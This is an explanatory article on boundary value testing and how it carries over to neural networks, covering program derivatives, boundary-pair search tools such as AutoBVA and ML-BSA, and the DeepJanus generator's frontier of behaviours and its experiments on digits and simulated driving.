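# Searching for the decision boundaries of neural networks as boundary value testing

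## Boundary value testing and what changes when the program is a neural network

Boundary value testing checks software at the inputs where its behaviour should change, such as the shortest password a form accepts or the temperature at which an alarm comes on. Testers have used it on ordinary programs for decades because programmers often get such limits slightly wrong and somebody has usually written down the correct ones.

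A neural network that sorts camera images into "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" also has a boundary where its output changes, but its developers trained it on examples and never chose where that boundary lies. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have built test generators, programs that search for new test inputs, to find such boundaries. The inputs they find can serve the same purpose as boundary values in an ordinary program only if certain assumptions hold, and testers of ordinary software rarely have to state those assumptions.

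### A limit check with one wrong operator

Suppose a car should show a warning when its coolant is at 110 degrees or more, and its sensor reports whole degrees from 0 to 150. The specification splits these readings into two equivalence classes, which are sets of inputs that the program should treat alike. Readings from 0 to 109 should produce no warning, and readings from 110 to 150 should produce one. If the program does treat all members of a class alike, one test per class is enough. According to Eclipse S-CORE's *Verification methods and derivation techniques*, a guide for developers of vehicle software, the tester can pick any member of the class.

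If the programmer typed "greater than 110" instead of "at least 110", tests at 50 and 130 would both still pass. The program would be wrong only at 110, and a tester who drew a hundred readings at random would have slightly less than an even chance of hitting it.

Boundary value analysis tests the edges of the classes. *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus* (Hamburg and Roman, 2025), a guide to a certification syllabus for software testers, defines the boundary values of a class as its minimum and maximum. For the coolant check, these are 0, 109, 110 and 150. The test at 110 exposes the fault if the tester has a way of knowing the correct output, which testers call a test oracle. Here the specification is the oracle. It requires a warning at 110, but none appears, so the test fails.

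Testing one value on each side of a limit can miss some errors. Hamburg and Roman work through a login field that must reject names of five characters or fewer. A programmer can write the check correctly in two ways ("at most 5" or "less than 6"), and each has five wrong versions that use a different comparison operator. Testing names of five and six characters exposes eight of the ten wrong versions. The other two, "equal to 5" and "not equal to 6", give the right result at both lengths, so catching them requires further tests at four and seven characters.

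According to Hamburg and Roman, testers look at the edges because developers make more errors there. The typical defect is a boundary that is slightly above or below its intended position, or missing. The empirical evidence for boundary value testing is weaker than its popularity suggests. Dobslaw, de Oliveira Neto and Feldt (2020), in *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis*, report that early comparisons with random testing cast doubt on the technique's value, while later ones favoured it. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) describes the empirical studies as giving no clear picture.

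Safety standards still recommend the technique. ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers the risk that remains when a system works as designed but performs too poorly. Part 6 of ISO 26262, on software, requires developers to derive the tests for each software unit using a list of four methods, including "analysis of boundary values" (ISO, 2018). It recommends this method at level A, the lowest of four risk levels, and highly recommends it at levels B, C and D. The method applies to interfaces, values that approach or cross a boundary, and values out of range. Eclipse S-CORE gives the usual rationale that errors tend to cluster at boundaries, so tests there find more defects than tests at arbitrary values.

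### The decision boundary and the intended boundary

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network classifier gives each class a confidence score, with the scores adding up to one, and outputs the class with the highest score. Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, give the example of a handwritten 5 for which a network produces high scores for both 5 and 6. If someone redraws the digit little by little until it is plainly a 6, at some point the score for 6 overtakes the score for 5.

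The decision boundary is the set of all inputs at which the top-ranked class changes. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) defines it formally, using ŷ(x) for the class that the network outputs on input x. An input x lies on the boundary between classes i and j if, for every distance ε > 0, there is an input x′ with ‖x − x′‖ < ε and {ŷ(x), ŷ(x′)} = {i, j}. This means that an arbitrarily small change to x can switch the output between i and j. The boundary of the whole classifier is the union of these sets over all pairs of classes.

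Weißl and colleagues use a stricter condition that requires the tied classes to share all the confidence equally, so two tied classes would each score 0.5. An image with scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 can lie on the decision boundary by the formal definition but fails this condition. The difference matters when a tool measures how close it has come to the boundary.

The intended boundary is the place where the correct answer changes, according to the specification or to human judgement. It can differ from the actual boundary in an ordinary program too, and Dobslaw and colleagues define boundary value testing as the comparison between the two, which they call the "expected" and "actual" boundaries. Their example is the Julia programming language's date library. In the version they examined, the library reported 31 December of the year 252,522,163,911,149 as the latest possible date, but it accepted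 the following day without an error. When they entered 31 December of a later year, the library returned a date whose day was 28, again with no error message.

Suppose a network takes a single number from 0 to 1 as input, and the correct answer is "low" below 0.50 and "high" from 0.50 upwards, but training has left the network's decision boundary at 0.53. Every input from 0.50 up to 0.53 fails, because the network outputs "low" where "high" is correct. A tester who knows the intended boundary will try 0.49 and 0.51 and find the fault at 0.51. A search tool can find the same fault without being given the intended boundary. It searches for the place where the output flips and returns 0.529 and 0.531, and an oracle then shows that the network's output for 0.529 is wrong.

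The network could also have a second fault, outputting "low" between 0.80 and 0.82, perhaps because its training data held nothing in that range. This would be an isolated failure region, a connected set of inputs on which the system gives a wrong answer, with correct behaviour on either side. None of the four tests just mentioned is near it. If all inputs are equally likely, the tester would miss two fifths of the failing inputs, and passing tests at 0.49 and 0.51 after a repair would give no reason to think these failures were gone.

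The isolated region has its own decision boundaries, at 0.80 and 0.82. Weißl and colleagues draw the same kind of boundary for image classifiers, where "internal" boundaries enclose pockets of error inside a class. The claim that failures lie near the boundary can therefore mean two things. If "the boundary" is the decision boundary, the claim is close to trivial for small failure regions, since the output has to change at the edge of any region that the intended boundary does not close off. It becomes a substantive claim about where training goes wrong if "the boundary" is the intended one, but then it is false for this isolated region.

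### Three premises

The argument for testing networks at their boundaries is that a tester who finds the boundary, and checks inputs on both sides of it, will find failures efficiently and learn something about the network. It needs three premises:

1. The boundary can be located.
2. What the search locates belongs to the network and not to the search tool.
3. Failures concentrate near it.

For ordinary programs, testers can mostly read the boundaries from the specification. *DSpec2Test* (2026) describes a tool of the same name for Dafny, a language in which programmers state formally what each routine must do. The tool reads the limits directly from these statements. For a routine that looks up position x in a sequence s, it fixes x at 0 in one test and at the last position in another, and leaves all other variables free. The tool depends on the specification for limits, and where a number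 has none, it falls back on a guess of −100 and 100.

Even without a specification, a program's limits are in its code. In *Inferring Equivalence Classes from Legacy Undocumented Embedded Binaries for ISO 26262-Compliant Testing*, De Luca, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) recover these limits from compiled automotive software whose documentation is missing or out of date. They use symbolic execution, which runs a function on symbols instead of numbers and records the conditions that lead to each path. They then merge the paths that have the same observable effect. In one of their examples, a function writes 1 for inputs above 1344, 2 for inputs from 540 to 688, and 3 for everything else. The three thresholds are constants in the program, so any tester can choose inputs on each side of them.

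The figure 0.53 results from all the network's weights together, rather than from a statement that compares the input with it, and the only general way to find it is to run the network and watch the output. This is easy with one input and still manageable with two. *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (2021) reports searches on ten classifiers that each took two numbers as input. The researchers could plot the pairs they found against the known theoretical borders, and every pair in a large random sample was in the right place.

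Boundary value testing is harder to apply to images because they have so many input values. In an example from Weißl and colleagues, a method that adds two integers needs 25 tests if the tester takes five values for each integer. Taking five values for each pixel of a 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digit gives 5 to the power of 784 combinations, a number with more than 500 digits, and nearly all of them would look like static. Hamburg and Roman call their method "not readily applicable" once the input has several dimensions. *Smoke Testing for Machine Learning* (2020) says that for learning algorithms, it is unclear where the boundaries of the valid inputs are.

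The intended boundary is even harder to locate. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) assessed whether each software requirement in the earlier 2011 edition of ISO 26262 could apply to machine learning. The standard assumes a complete specification, but there is none for "pedestrian". They estimate that only about half of the recommended testing methods, weighted by strength of recommendation, remain usable without a specification, even if people can understand how the component works inside.

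They conclude that boundary value analysis applies given a partial specification. One of their examples is that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall. This gives a boundary to test, but it determines the correct answer on only one side. Above eight feet, the answer is "no pedestrian". Just below eight feet, the object may or may not be a pedestrian, so a person has to look at the picture and act as the oracle.

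The boundary in the coolant check clearly belongs to the program, not the tool. Two testers with different tools will both arrive at 110, because the constant is in the code and whole numbers come in order, with none between 109 and 110. An image classifier's boundary is a surface in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A tool returns only some points on or near that surface, and which points it returns depends on how it can change an image. A tool that bends pen strokes will turn a 5 into a 6 along a different route from a tool that alters pixels at random, so the two will cross the boundary in different places. The tool that alters pixels may cross it only at smudged images outside the validity domain, the set of inputs the system is expected to handle.

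Direct evidence that the choice of tool matters comes from Weißl and colleagues, who ran three generators against image classifiers for the same datasets. Their own, Mimicry, came closer to the decision boundary, while the other two produced mainly corrupted or invalid images. They present this as a result in favour of Mimicry, and it may well be, but it also means that someone who had used only one of the other tools would have reached different conclusions about the classifiers' boundaries.

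Testers expect failures in ordinary programs to concentrate near the boundary because of how people make mistakes. Someone types the wrong operator or is off by one, and the program fails next to the limit they were writing. Testers can therefore worry less about the interior of a class. In the classic reasoning, as *Smoke Testing for Machine Learning* summarises it, a loop that works for zero repetitions, for one and for the maximum should also work for the numbers in between. An exception in the middle would normally need its own branch, which a reviewer could find in the code.

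Programmers do not write a network's decision boundary by hand, so that kind of mistake does not arise. Faults come from training, for instance from badly chosen learning parameters or from data that do not represent the inputs the network will receive. Some of these faults may well shift a boundary, for example from 0.50 to 0.53, and a network plausibly does worst on inputs that people also find ambiguous. But Salay and Czarnecki point out that the cases that matter most for safety are often rare, so even a representative training set may contain few of them. Failures on such cases would cluster where training examples are scarce, which need not be near any boundary a person would draw between the classes.

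## Pairs of nearby inputs that receive different outputs

A search can only return points on or near a network's boundary, so many tools return them as boundary pairs. A boundary pair is two nearby inputs that receive different outputs, such as 109 and 110 degrees in the coolant check. The boundary lies between them, and the closer they are, the more precisely the pair locates it.

Researchers first worked out how to search for such pairs in ordinary programs, then applied the method to classifiers. It works well when the inputs are a few measured quantities. Images are harder because almost every image is very close to a boundary that has little to do with what the image shows.

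### Scoring a pair

A search needs a score by which to rank pairs. Feldt and Dobslaw (2019), in *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search*, took theirs from calculus. The derivative of a function measures how fast the output changes as the input changes, and it starts from the difference quotient (f(a) − f(b)) / (a − b). Programs often take or return things that nobody can subtract, such as text or error messages, so Feldt and Dobslaw replaced both subtractions with distance functions:

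PD(a, b) = d_out(P(a), P(b)) / d_in(a, b)

P(a) is the output of program P on input a, d_out measures how different two outputs are, and d_in measures how different two inputs are. The original definition of "program derivative" covers only the case where b is the closest possible input to a, but later work uses the term for any pair.

*Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* illustrates the score with a much-copied function that turns a number of bytes into readable text. The function returns "99.9 kB" for 99,949 bytes and "100.0 kB" for 99,950. If the output distance is the difference in text length, this pair scores 1, because its outputs and its inputs are both 1 apart. The pair 99,949 and 99,951 scores 0.5, because its inputs are 2 apart. Two inputs that both return "100.0 kB" score 0.

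What counts as a boundary depends on how the distance between outputs is measured. If distance is the difference in text length, the step from 9 to 10 bytes also scores 1, although few testers would care about it, while two different outputs of equal length score 0. By default, Feldt and Dobslaw use a distance based on file compression, which works on any kind of data because outputs with more in common compress better together.

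One demonstration of the score used a program that adds two numbers and must reject negative inputs, as well as any input or sum of 6 or more. When the score was computed across a grid of inputs from −2 to 8 and each point was coloured by the result, dark lines traced a triangle around the valid inputs. A second program, which accepted sums it should have rejected, gave a visibly larger valid region. Both maps could be drawn without a specification, but a reader would need to know the specification to tell which program was wrong.

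### Squeezing a pair together

Two inputs drawn at random are usually far apart, so a tool has to bring them together. In *Finding a boundary between valid and invalid regions of the input space*, Marculescu and Feldt (2018) changed valid test cases step by step to push them into the invalid region. This produced two sets of tests a small distance apart, one on each side of the boundary. Later papers call this narrowing "boundary squeezing".

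The simplest way to bring the two inputs of a pair closer together is bisection. In the earlier example, the network takes one number and should switch from "low" to "high" at 0.50, but switches at 0.53. The search starts with 0.1, which the network classifies as "low", and 0.9, which it classifies as "high". It then tests the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends receive different outputs, and repeats until the ends are at most 0.01 apart.

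| Query | Midpoint | Output | Remaining pair | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | low | 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | high | 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | high | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.55 | high | 0.5 and 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.525 | low | 0.525 and 0.55 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.5375 | high | 0.525 and 0.5375 | 0.0125 |
| 7 | 0.53125 | high | 0.525 and 0.53125 | 0.00625 |

Each query halves the distance between the two inputs, so reducing it from D to t takes log2(D / t) queries, rounded up. Going from 0.8 to 0.01 takes seven queries, since log2(0.8 / 0.01) is about 6.3. Going from 0.8 to 0.0001 would take thirteen.

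This search misses the network's isolated failure region between 0.80 and 0.82. When the line between the two starting inputs crosses several boundaries, bisection returns only one of them. It would find an edge of the small region only if a starting input or a midpoint happened to fall inside it.

### Automated detection for ordinary programs

Dobslaw and colleagues introduced the term "boundary value exploration" for techniques that suggest candidate boundaries to a tester, even when the specification is incomplete or missing. One of their algorithms started at the latest date that Julia's date library officially supports and moved forward one day at a time. It stopped when the difference between two neighbouring outputs was more than three standard deviations above the mean. This happened 280 days past the official maximum, where the library handled 7 October correctly but returned nonsense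 for 8 October.

Checking every neighbour takes too long when the input space is large. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* describes a tool, AutoBVA, that instead samples starting inputs from the whole space and searches near each one. It has two strategies for this search. Neighbour sampling changes an argument of the function by one and compares the outputs. Boundary crossing search picks one argument and a direction, takes larger and larger steps until the output changes enough, and then narrows the gap between the two inputs.

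Each strategy ran ten times on each of four functions. In ten-minute runs on the date function, neighbour sampling found about 4,350 pairs per run and boundary crossing search about 900. But sorting all the pairs into 11 clusters of similar behaviour showed that neighbour sampling had reached only 5 clusters, while boundary crossing search had reached 7.5 on average. A large number of pairs can therefore mean that a tool found the same few boundaries many times.

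A tester would be unlikely to look for some of the boundaries. In a function that classifies body mass index, a person one centimetre tall goes from "underweight" to "severely obese" when their weight rises from zero to one kilogram. None of the four functions had a formal specification, so the researchers could not formally say which findings were faults. *Automated Exploration and Explanation of Software Boundaries* (Akbarova, 2026) reports that AutoBVA uncovered unexpected behaviour in Julia's standard library, which led to a documented fix.

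Akbarova also identifies two problems with relying on the program derivative. Many of the highest-scoring pairs are redundant, so her tool, SETBVE, keeps the best pair for each of many kinds of behaviour. The second problem is that no benchmark of functions with known boundaries exists, so researchers can show that one tool finds more than another, but not how much both have missed.

### Spreading pairs along a classifier's boundary

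Dobslaw and Feldt (2024), in *Automated Boundary Identification for Machine Learning Classifiers*, adapted the method to trained classifiers. Their ML Boundary Spanning Algorithm, or ML-BSA, repeats three steps:

1. It picks two classes at random and draws one training example from each.
2. It squeezes the two examples together until they differ in every input feature by less than a thousandth of that feature's range in the training data. If this takes more than three seconds, it gives up on the pair.
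3. It adds the new pair to a set of fixed size if doing so makes the set more diverse.

ML-BSA uses differential evolution for the squeeze, a search method that keeps a population of candidates and improves it by combining them. The population starts with the original pair and nine slightly altered copies. The score is the program derivative, with a small constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The output distance is 1 if the classes differ and 0 if they are the same, so for any pair that straddles a boundary, maximizing the score means minimizing the distance between the inputs. This output distance also treats all errors alike, so confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist counts the same as confusing one with an empty road.

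The third step measures how far each pair is from its two nearest neighbours in the set:

diversity = (1 / n) × Σ (distance to nearest pair + distance to second-nearest pair)

The sum runs over all n pairs. ML-BSA finds the pair with the smallest total distance to its two neighbours and replaces it with the new pair if doing so increases the diversity of the set. This gradually replaces crowded pairs with pairs from less explored parts of the boundary.

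Dobslaw and Feldt tested this on seven datasets, one synthetic and six public, with 2 to 13 input features. The public ones covered subjects such as Titanic passengers, wine and heart disease. For each dataset they trained a decision tree of depth 7, which classifies an input with at most seven successive tests on its features. They ran ML-BSA ten times per dataset with and without the diversity step, for sets of 10 and 20 pairs. The diversity step increased the average distance to the two nearest neighbours in every case, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4, and made the spacing more even.

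This evidence is weaker than it looks because the version with the diversity step ran for 2,000 iterations and chose among the pairs it found, while the other version kept the first 10 or 20. The measure of success was also the quantity that the diversity step maximizes. The experiment therefore shows that the step works as intended, but not how much of the boundary the pairs cover. A plot of the two-feature synthetic dataset does show smaller gaps along the boundary. Dobslaw and Feldt also reduced the results for the four-feature iris flower dataset to a two-dimensional plot, but found it inconclusive.

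The units of the features probably matter too. With 20 pairs and the diversity step, the average was about 4 for iris and about 189,000 for the "adult" dataset, which suggests that the distance was calculated from unscaled features. If one feature has values in the hundreds of thousands and another only goes up to 100, a set that counts as diverse may vary widely in the first feature and hardly at all in the second.

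None of the classifiers was a neural network. ML-BSA uses only a classifier's outputs, so it could in principle be applied to a neural network, and Dobslaw and Feldt expect most networks to run fast enough. But a decision tree is a much easier case, because a tree of depth 7 contains at most 127 thresholds and anyone with access to the tree can read them off. Dobslaw and Feldt leave images and audio to future work.

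### Who decides whether the boundary is in the right place

None of these searches needs an oracle. With ML-BSA, a person compares the boundary with what they expected. This saves a lot of labelling, since they only have to look at 10 or 20 pairs, but they still have to understand why the tool is showing them a particular pair.

To study whether machine-written explanations could help, Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026), in *Understanding on the Edge*, asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 to explain 20 boundary pairs from four ordinary functions in at most 150 characters each. In one pair, an email address with a single dot before the @ sign was valid and the same address with two consecutive dots was not. Twenty-seven software professionals (14 practitioners and 13 researchers) rated the explanations for clarity, correctness, completeness and usefulness without being told that a language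 model had written them. Of the ratings, 63.5% were positive and 17% were negative. All but two respondents said they would or might consider using a testing tool that gave such explanations.

The explanation that did worst concerned two dates, 5 August in the years 199 and 200. GPT-4.1 wrote that the output's year field grew from three digits to four, but both outputs, "0199-08-05" and "0200-08-05", have four-digit years. This pair may not mark a boundary, since the function does the same thing in both cases. The researchers had selected it from the pairs with the highest program derivatives for that function, so the high score may reflect a change in the digits rather than in behaviour, and GPT-4.1 then gave a false reason for it. Some respondents complained that other pairs did not test a boundary.

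The study measured what people thought of the explanations, not whether they became better at spotting misplaced boundaries, and it had no human-written explanations for comparison. The researchers recruited respondents through their own professional contacts, and six did not finish the survey. The respondents' task was also easier than checking a neural network, because most people know roughly what a date function should do.

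### Why closeness in pixels is not enough

Bisection takes few queries for images, as it does for single numbers. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, two images of 28 by 28 pixels are at most 28 apart, since the square root of 784 is 28. Fifteen queries are therefore enough to bring any two of them within 0.001 of each other. But the pixel-by-pixel midpoint between a 5 and a 6 shows both digits overlaid at half brightness. Bisection ends with two practically identical images of this kind, and neither clearly shows one digit or the other.

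Minimal-perturbation methods start with a single image and look for the smallest change that alters the network's output. To see why this change can be tiny, suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of the 784 pixels by either 0.5 or −0.5, adds up the results, and outputs "5" if the total is above zero. An image with a total of 4 is well on the "5" side. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by 784 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 3.92. A change of slightly more than 1% of the brightness range in each pixel is therefore enough to cross the boundary, provided that no pixel is already at its limit.

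For a linear classifier with total f(x) and weights w, the shortest distance to the boundary is |f(x)| / ‖w‖, which here is 4 / 14, or about 0.29. Turning 25 black pixels white moves an image by 5, about 17 times as far. Many small pixel changes add up to a large effect on the output while barely altering the picture.

DeepFool, a minimal-perturbation method, approximates the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats from the new image until the class changes. For ordinary image classifiers, methods like this find a boundary very close to almost any image, and the change needed to cross it is usually too small for a person to notice.

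Nearly every clear 5 has a boundary pair right beside it, with an extremely high program derivative. These pairs are evidence that the network is fragile, which matters if an attacker can alter the images, but they do not help a tester find out how sloppy a 5 can get before the network misreads it. ML-BSA's diversity step would not solve this, because it could return 20 widely spaced pairs in which the two images differ only by faint noise.

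A boundary pair is informative only if the quantities the search changes mean something to the person reading the result. In the coolant check, one degree is a small change in the engine as well as in the number. Akbarova notes the same problem with text, where it is unclear what a "small shift" would be. For ordinary functions, she has a language model devise ways of changing the inputs during the search, which costs a few dollars per run. For handwritten digits, DeepJanus moves the control points of a pen stroke instead of changing pixels, so a small step in the search is also a small change in how someone might have written the digit.

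## The frontier of behaviours and the DeepJanus generator

DeepJanus (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) is a test generator for neural networks and software that contains them. Like ML-BSA, it returns pairs of similar inputs, but the system under test must handle one input of each pair correctly and the other wrongly. Riccio and Tonella call the set of all such pairs the frontier of behaviours. In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, they propose judging a system by where its frontier lies and try this on digit classifiers and simulated cars.

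### How the frontier differs from the decision boundary

A classifier can have a decision boundary without having a frontier. If the one-number network from the earlier example had learned its task perfectly, it would still switch from "low" to "high" at 0.50 but answer correctly on both sides. Because it switches at 0.53 instead, it gets 0.529 wrong and 0.531 right, so the two inputs form a frontier pair. The edges of its isolated failure region are also on the frontier.

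DeepJanus needs a correct answer for every input it creates, so that it can identify which member of a pair the network gets wrong. For digits, it assumes that a changed image keeps the label of its seed. If the search bends a 5 until it is plainly a 6, the tool counts the output "6" as a failure. DeepJanus therefore finds the decision boundary around the seed's class, and people have to decide afterwards which failures are real.

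The frontier also applies to systems without classes. A lane-keeping network takes a camera image and outputs a steering angle, which is a continuous number, so it has no top-ranked class to change and no decision boundary. Leaving the lane is still an obvious failure, so two similar roads form a frontier pair if the car stays in its lane on one and leaves it on the other. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) applies the idea to a vehicle's starting state, searching for pairs of states where the car completes the track from one and fails from the other.

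### The quality check

Riccio and Tonella propose that a system passes if its frontier lies outside the validity domain, and that any frontier input inside the domain counts as a deficiency. A good digit classifier may misread a 5, but only once it is illegible or looks like another digit. They motivate the check with ISO 21448. By their summary, engineers following the standard should identify unsafe situations and show that these are sufficiently implausible.

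For digits, the check compares the decision boundary with the intended boundary. The classifier passes if it keeps labelling the image "5" at least until people stop seeing a 5. This is strict, since a single legible 5 on the wrong side of the decision boundary is enough to fail the classifier.

### Bending strokes and roads

DeepJanus changes a simplified model of the input instead of the input itself. For digits, it uses the program Potrace to turn the image into outlines made of Bézier curves. Each curve has a start point, an end point and two control points that determine how it bends. DeepJanus moves one of these points and draws the result as a new 28 by 28 pixel image. This can distort a stroke but cannot add noise to the background, so after a small change the image usually still looks handwritten.

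DeepJanus represents a road as a smooth curve (a Catmull-Rom spline) through a series of control points, and changes the road by moving those points. The BeamNG driving simulator then renders the curve as a two-lane asphalt road across grass. The road must fit inside a square of fixed size, must not cross itself, and must start and end at different points.

### Two scores for each pair

Like the squeeze in ML-BSA, the search improves a population of candidate pairs. DeepJanus creates the first pairs by copying a seed twice and altering one copy. It then gives every pair two scores.

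The first score rewards a pair for being unlike the pairs already found and for having two similar members:

f1(x) = spars(x, A) − k × dist(m1, m2), to be maximized

Here x is the pair, m1 and m2 are its members, and A is the archive, a list of the frontier pairs found so far. The sparseness term, spars, is the distance from x to the nearest pair in the archive. In early trials without this term, Riccio and Tonella found that the search got stuck in a tiny part of the frontier. For digits, dist is the straight-line distance between the pixel values. For roads, it is a weighted edit distance, which measures how much of one road's sequence of points and angles would have to change to produce the other's.

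The constant k determines how much closeness within a pair counts. Suppose one pair is 6 away from the archive and its members are 2 apart, while another is 5 away and its members are 0.5 apart. With k = 1 they score 4 and 4.5, so the tighter pair scores higher, but with k = 0.1 they score 5.8 and 4.95, so the pair farther from the archive does. Riccio and Tonella say that k can safely be 1 but suggest lowering it if the archive ends up small. They used 0.1 for digits and 0.01 for roads, so their searches gave more weight to distance from the archive than to closeness within a pair.

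The second score measures how close a pair is to the frontier:

f2(x) = eval(m1) × eval(m2) if this product is positive, and −1 otherwise, to be minimized

The function eval is positive when the system behaves correctly and negative when it fails. For digits, it is the confidence in the correct class minus the highest confidence in any other class. The table shows this calculation for four invented pairs whose seed is a 5.

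| Pair | First image: score for 5, best other score | Second image: score for 5, best other score | eval values | Product | f2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clearly right | 0.90, 0.06 | 0.80, 0.15 | 0.84 and 0.65 | 0.546 | 0.546 |
| Both barely right | 0.54, 0.44 | 0.52, 0.47 | 0.10 and 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.54, 0.44 | 0.46, 0.52 | 0.10 and −0.06 | −0.006 | −1 |
| Both wrong | 0.30, 0.60 | 0.35, 0.55 | −0.30 and −0.20 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

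The third pair straddles the frontier and gets the best possible score. The last pair scores better than the first even though the network misreads both of its images, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. This is deliberate or at least useful, since a pair slightly past the frontier is also near it. Its score improves as either image moves closer to being classified correctly, but the pair cannot enter the archive unless one of them is classified correctly.

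Every straddling pair scores −1, however far apart its members are. Only the distance term in f1 brings the members closer together, and its weight was low in both experiments.

For driving, eval is half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane during the drive. In a lane 4 metres wide, a car that strays up to 1.5 metres from the centre scores 0.5, and one that strays up to 2.3 metres scores −0.3. A pair of roads with these two results would lie on opposite sides of the frontier.

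### The archive, mutation and repopulation

A straddling pair enters the archive if its distance from the nearest archived pair is above a threshold. Otherwise, the archive keeps whichever of the two pairs has members closer together. The threshold, which was 4 for digits and 35 for roads, controls how finely the archive covers the frontier, so the number of pairs that DeepJanus returns depends partly on the tester's choice and is not a count of faults.

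In each generation, DeepJanus picks promising pairs and mutates each one by moving a control point of one member by a random amount. It tries again if the result breaks a constraint or is identical to its parent or partner. NSGA-II then selects the survivors. It ranks highest the pairs that no other pair beats on both scores together, and breaks ties in favour of pairs in less crowded parts of the population. A run on digits uses 100 pairs and 4,000 generations, which creates about 400,000 altered images. A run on roads, where every test is a simulated drive, uses 12 pairs and 100 generations, which creates about 1,200 altered roads.

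DeepJanus chooses which point to move at random, without using any information about the network. *XMutant* (2025) presents a generator that uses explanations of the network's output to choose the point, with DeepJanus as the random baseline.

Repopulation replaces some of the population with fresh pairs made from the seeds, in case the search gets stuck. The preprint and the conference paper describe it differently. In the preprint, DeepJanus replaces a random number of the worst pairs, preferably using seeds that have not yet led to a frontier pair. In the conference paper, Riccio and Tonella replace pairs whose seed is already represented in the archive, and stop once every seed is represented. Anyone who wants to repeat the experiments would need to check the published code.

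### How many frontier digits people could read

Riccio and Tonella trained the same network design twice on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One version classified 99.11% of the test images correctly. The other, trained with a learning rate a thousand times lower, reached 84.34%. They then took 90 misclassified images from each version's frontier, nine per digit, and asked 20 crowdworkers which digit each image showed.

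The crowdworkers recognized the seed's digit in 69 of the 90 images for the accurate classifier and in 82 of the 90 for the weaker one. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.014) and in the expected direction. But the accurate classifier still fails the quality check on 77% of the images.

Failure was almost certain, because an accuracy of 99.11% on 10,000 test images means 89 errors before any search begins, and a person could presumably read at least some of those 89 digits. The check therefore adds little as a pass-or-fail test for a classifier with known errors. Riccio and Tonella instead emphasize that the accurate classifier's frontier images were hard for people too. On a scale from −2 to 2, the crowdworkers' average confidence in the images they recognized was 0.46, between "borderline" and "quite confident", compared with 1.52 for the weaker classifier. This suggests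 that the accurate classifier's failures are more excusable, though the difference is one of degree.

The counts are somewhat uncertain. Only one person saw each image, and they had to choose a digit from 0 to 9, with no option for "not a digit", so some illegible images may have passed as valid through a lucky guess. The study also made the opposite error. If the search turned a 5 into a perfectly clear 6, the study counted the image as invalid, even though the network may have classified it correctly.

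### How many frontier roads met the design guideline

For lane keeping, both versions of the network learned to imitate the simulator's autopilot. The poorly trained version's training data contained only one road, shaped like a sine wave, while the other's included 30 varied, automatically generated roads.

Riccio and Tonella judged the roads by an American highway design guideline, so they did not need human judges. The guideline recommends that curves have a radius of at least 47 feet where the speed limit is 15 miles per hour, the speed of the simulated car. They counted any road with a tighter curve as invalid. Only 1 of the 142 frontier roads for the well-trained car met the guideline, by less than five inches, compared with 56 of the 229 for the poorly trained car.

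This is the clearest result in the paper, and it supports the quality check much more than the result for digits does. The well-trained car almost passes, while the other plainly fails on roads that an engineer might build. However, the guideline is for designing roads, and a car may meet bends that fall outside it. The invalid roads for the well-trained car had a tightest curve of 37 feet on average, which a car could encounter in a car park.

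The larger limitation is that DeepJanus varied only the shape of the road. Every drive was on flat ground on a clear day, with the same asphalt, grass and lane markings. The result is evidence that the well-trained car rarely fails on reasonable road shapes in these conditions. A car that left its lane whenever the sun was low could have produced the same 142 roads, because the control points don't affect the lighting.

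### What the frontier radius measures

Riccio and Tonella also wanted a single number for the size of a frontier. They defined the radius as the average distance of the frontier inputs from a reference input Ω that any system should handle:

radius(S) = (1 / |S|) × Σ dist(m, Ω)

The sum runs over all inputs m in the set S. The inner radius uses the inputs the system handles correctly, and the outer radius uses the ones it gets wrong. Ω is a straight road when the inputs are roads, and when they are digits it is the same digit in Freestyle Script, a computer font that resembles handwriting. A better system should have a larger radius, because it should tolerate larger departures from the simple case.

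The table gives the averages over ten runs per system. It includes DLFuzz, an earlier tool that changes pixels to look for misclassified images. DLFuzz returns only the failing image, so it has no inner radius.

| Measurement | Well-trained system | Poorly trained system | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJanus, digits, inner | 10.58 | 10.28 | 2.8% | 0.0003 |
| DeepJanus, digits, outer | 10.60 | 10.33 | 2.6% | 0.0006 |
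| DeepJanus, roads, inner | 55.97 | 52.85 | 5.9% | 0.018 |
| DeepJanus, roads, outer | 57.24 | 55.57 | 3.0% | 0.093 |
| DLFuzz, digits, outer | 9.89 | 9.98 | −0.9% | 0.385 |

The DeepJanus radii all differ in the expected direction, but only by a few per cent. For roads, the difference in outer radius is not significant at the usual 0.05 level, although the paper's text describes it as significant.

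The low p-values are also easy to over-interpret. Each test compares ten runs on one network with ten on another, so it shows that DeepJanus gives repeatable results on those two networks, not that better networks generally have larger radii. For digits, the two networks differed in accuracy by 15 percentage points, so an ordinary test set already distinguished them. The experiment does not test whether the radius can distinguish two networks that do equally well on the test set, which a tester would want to know.

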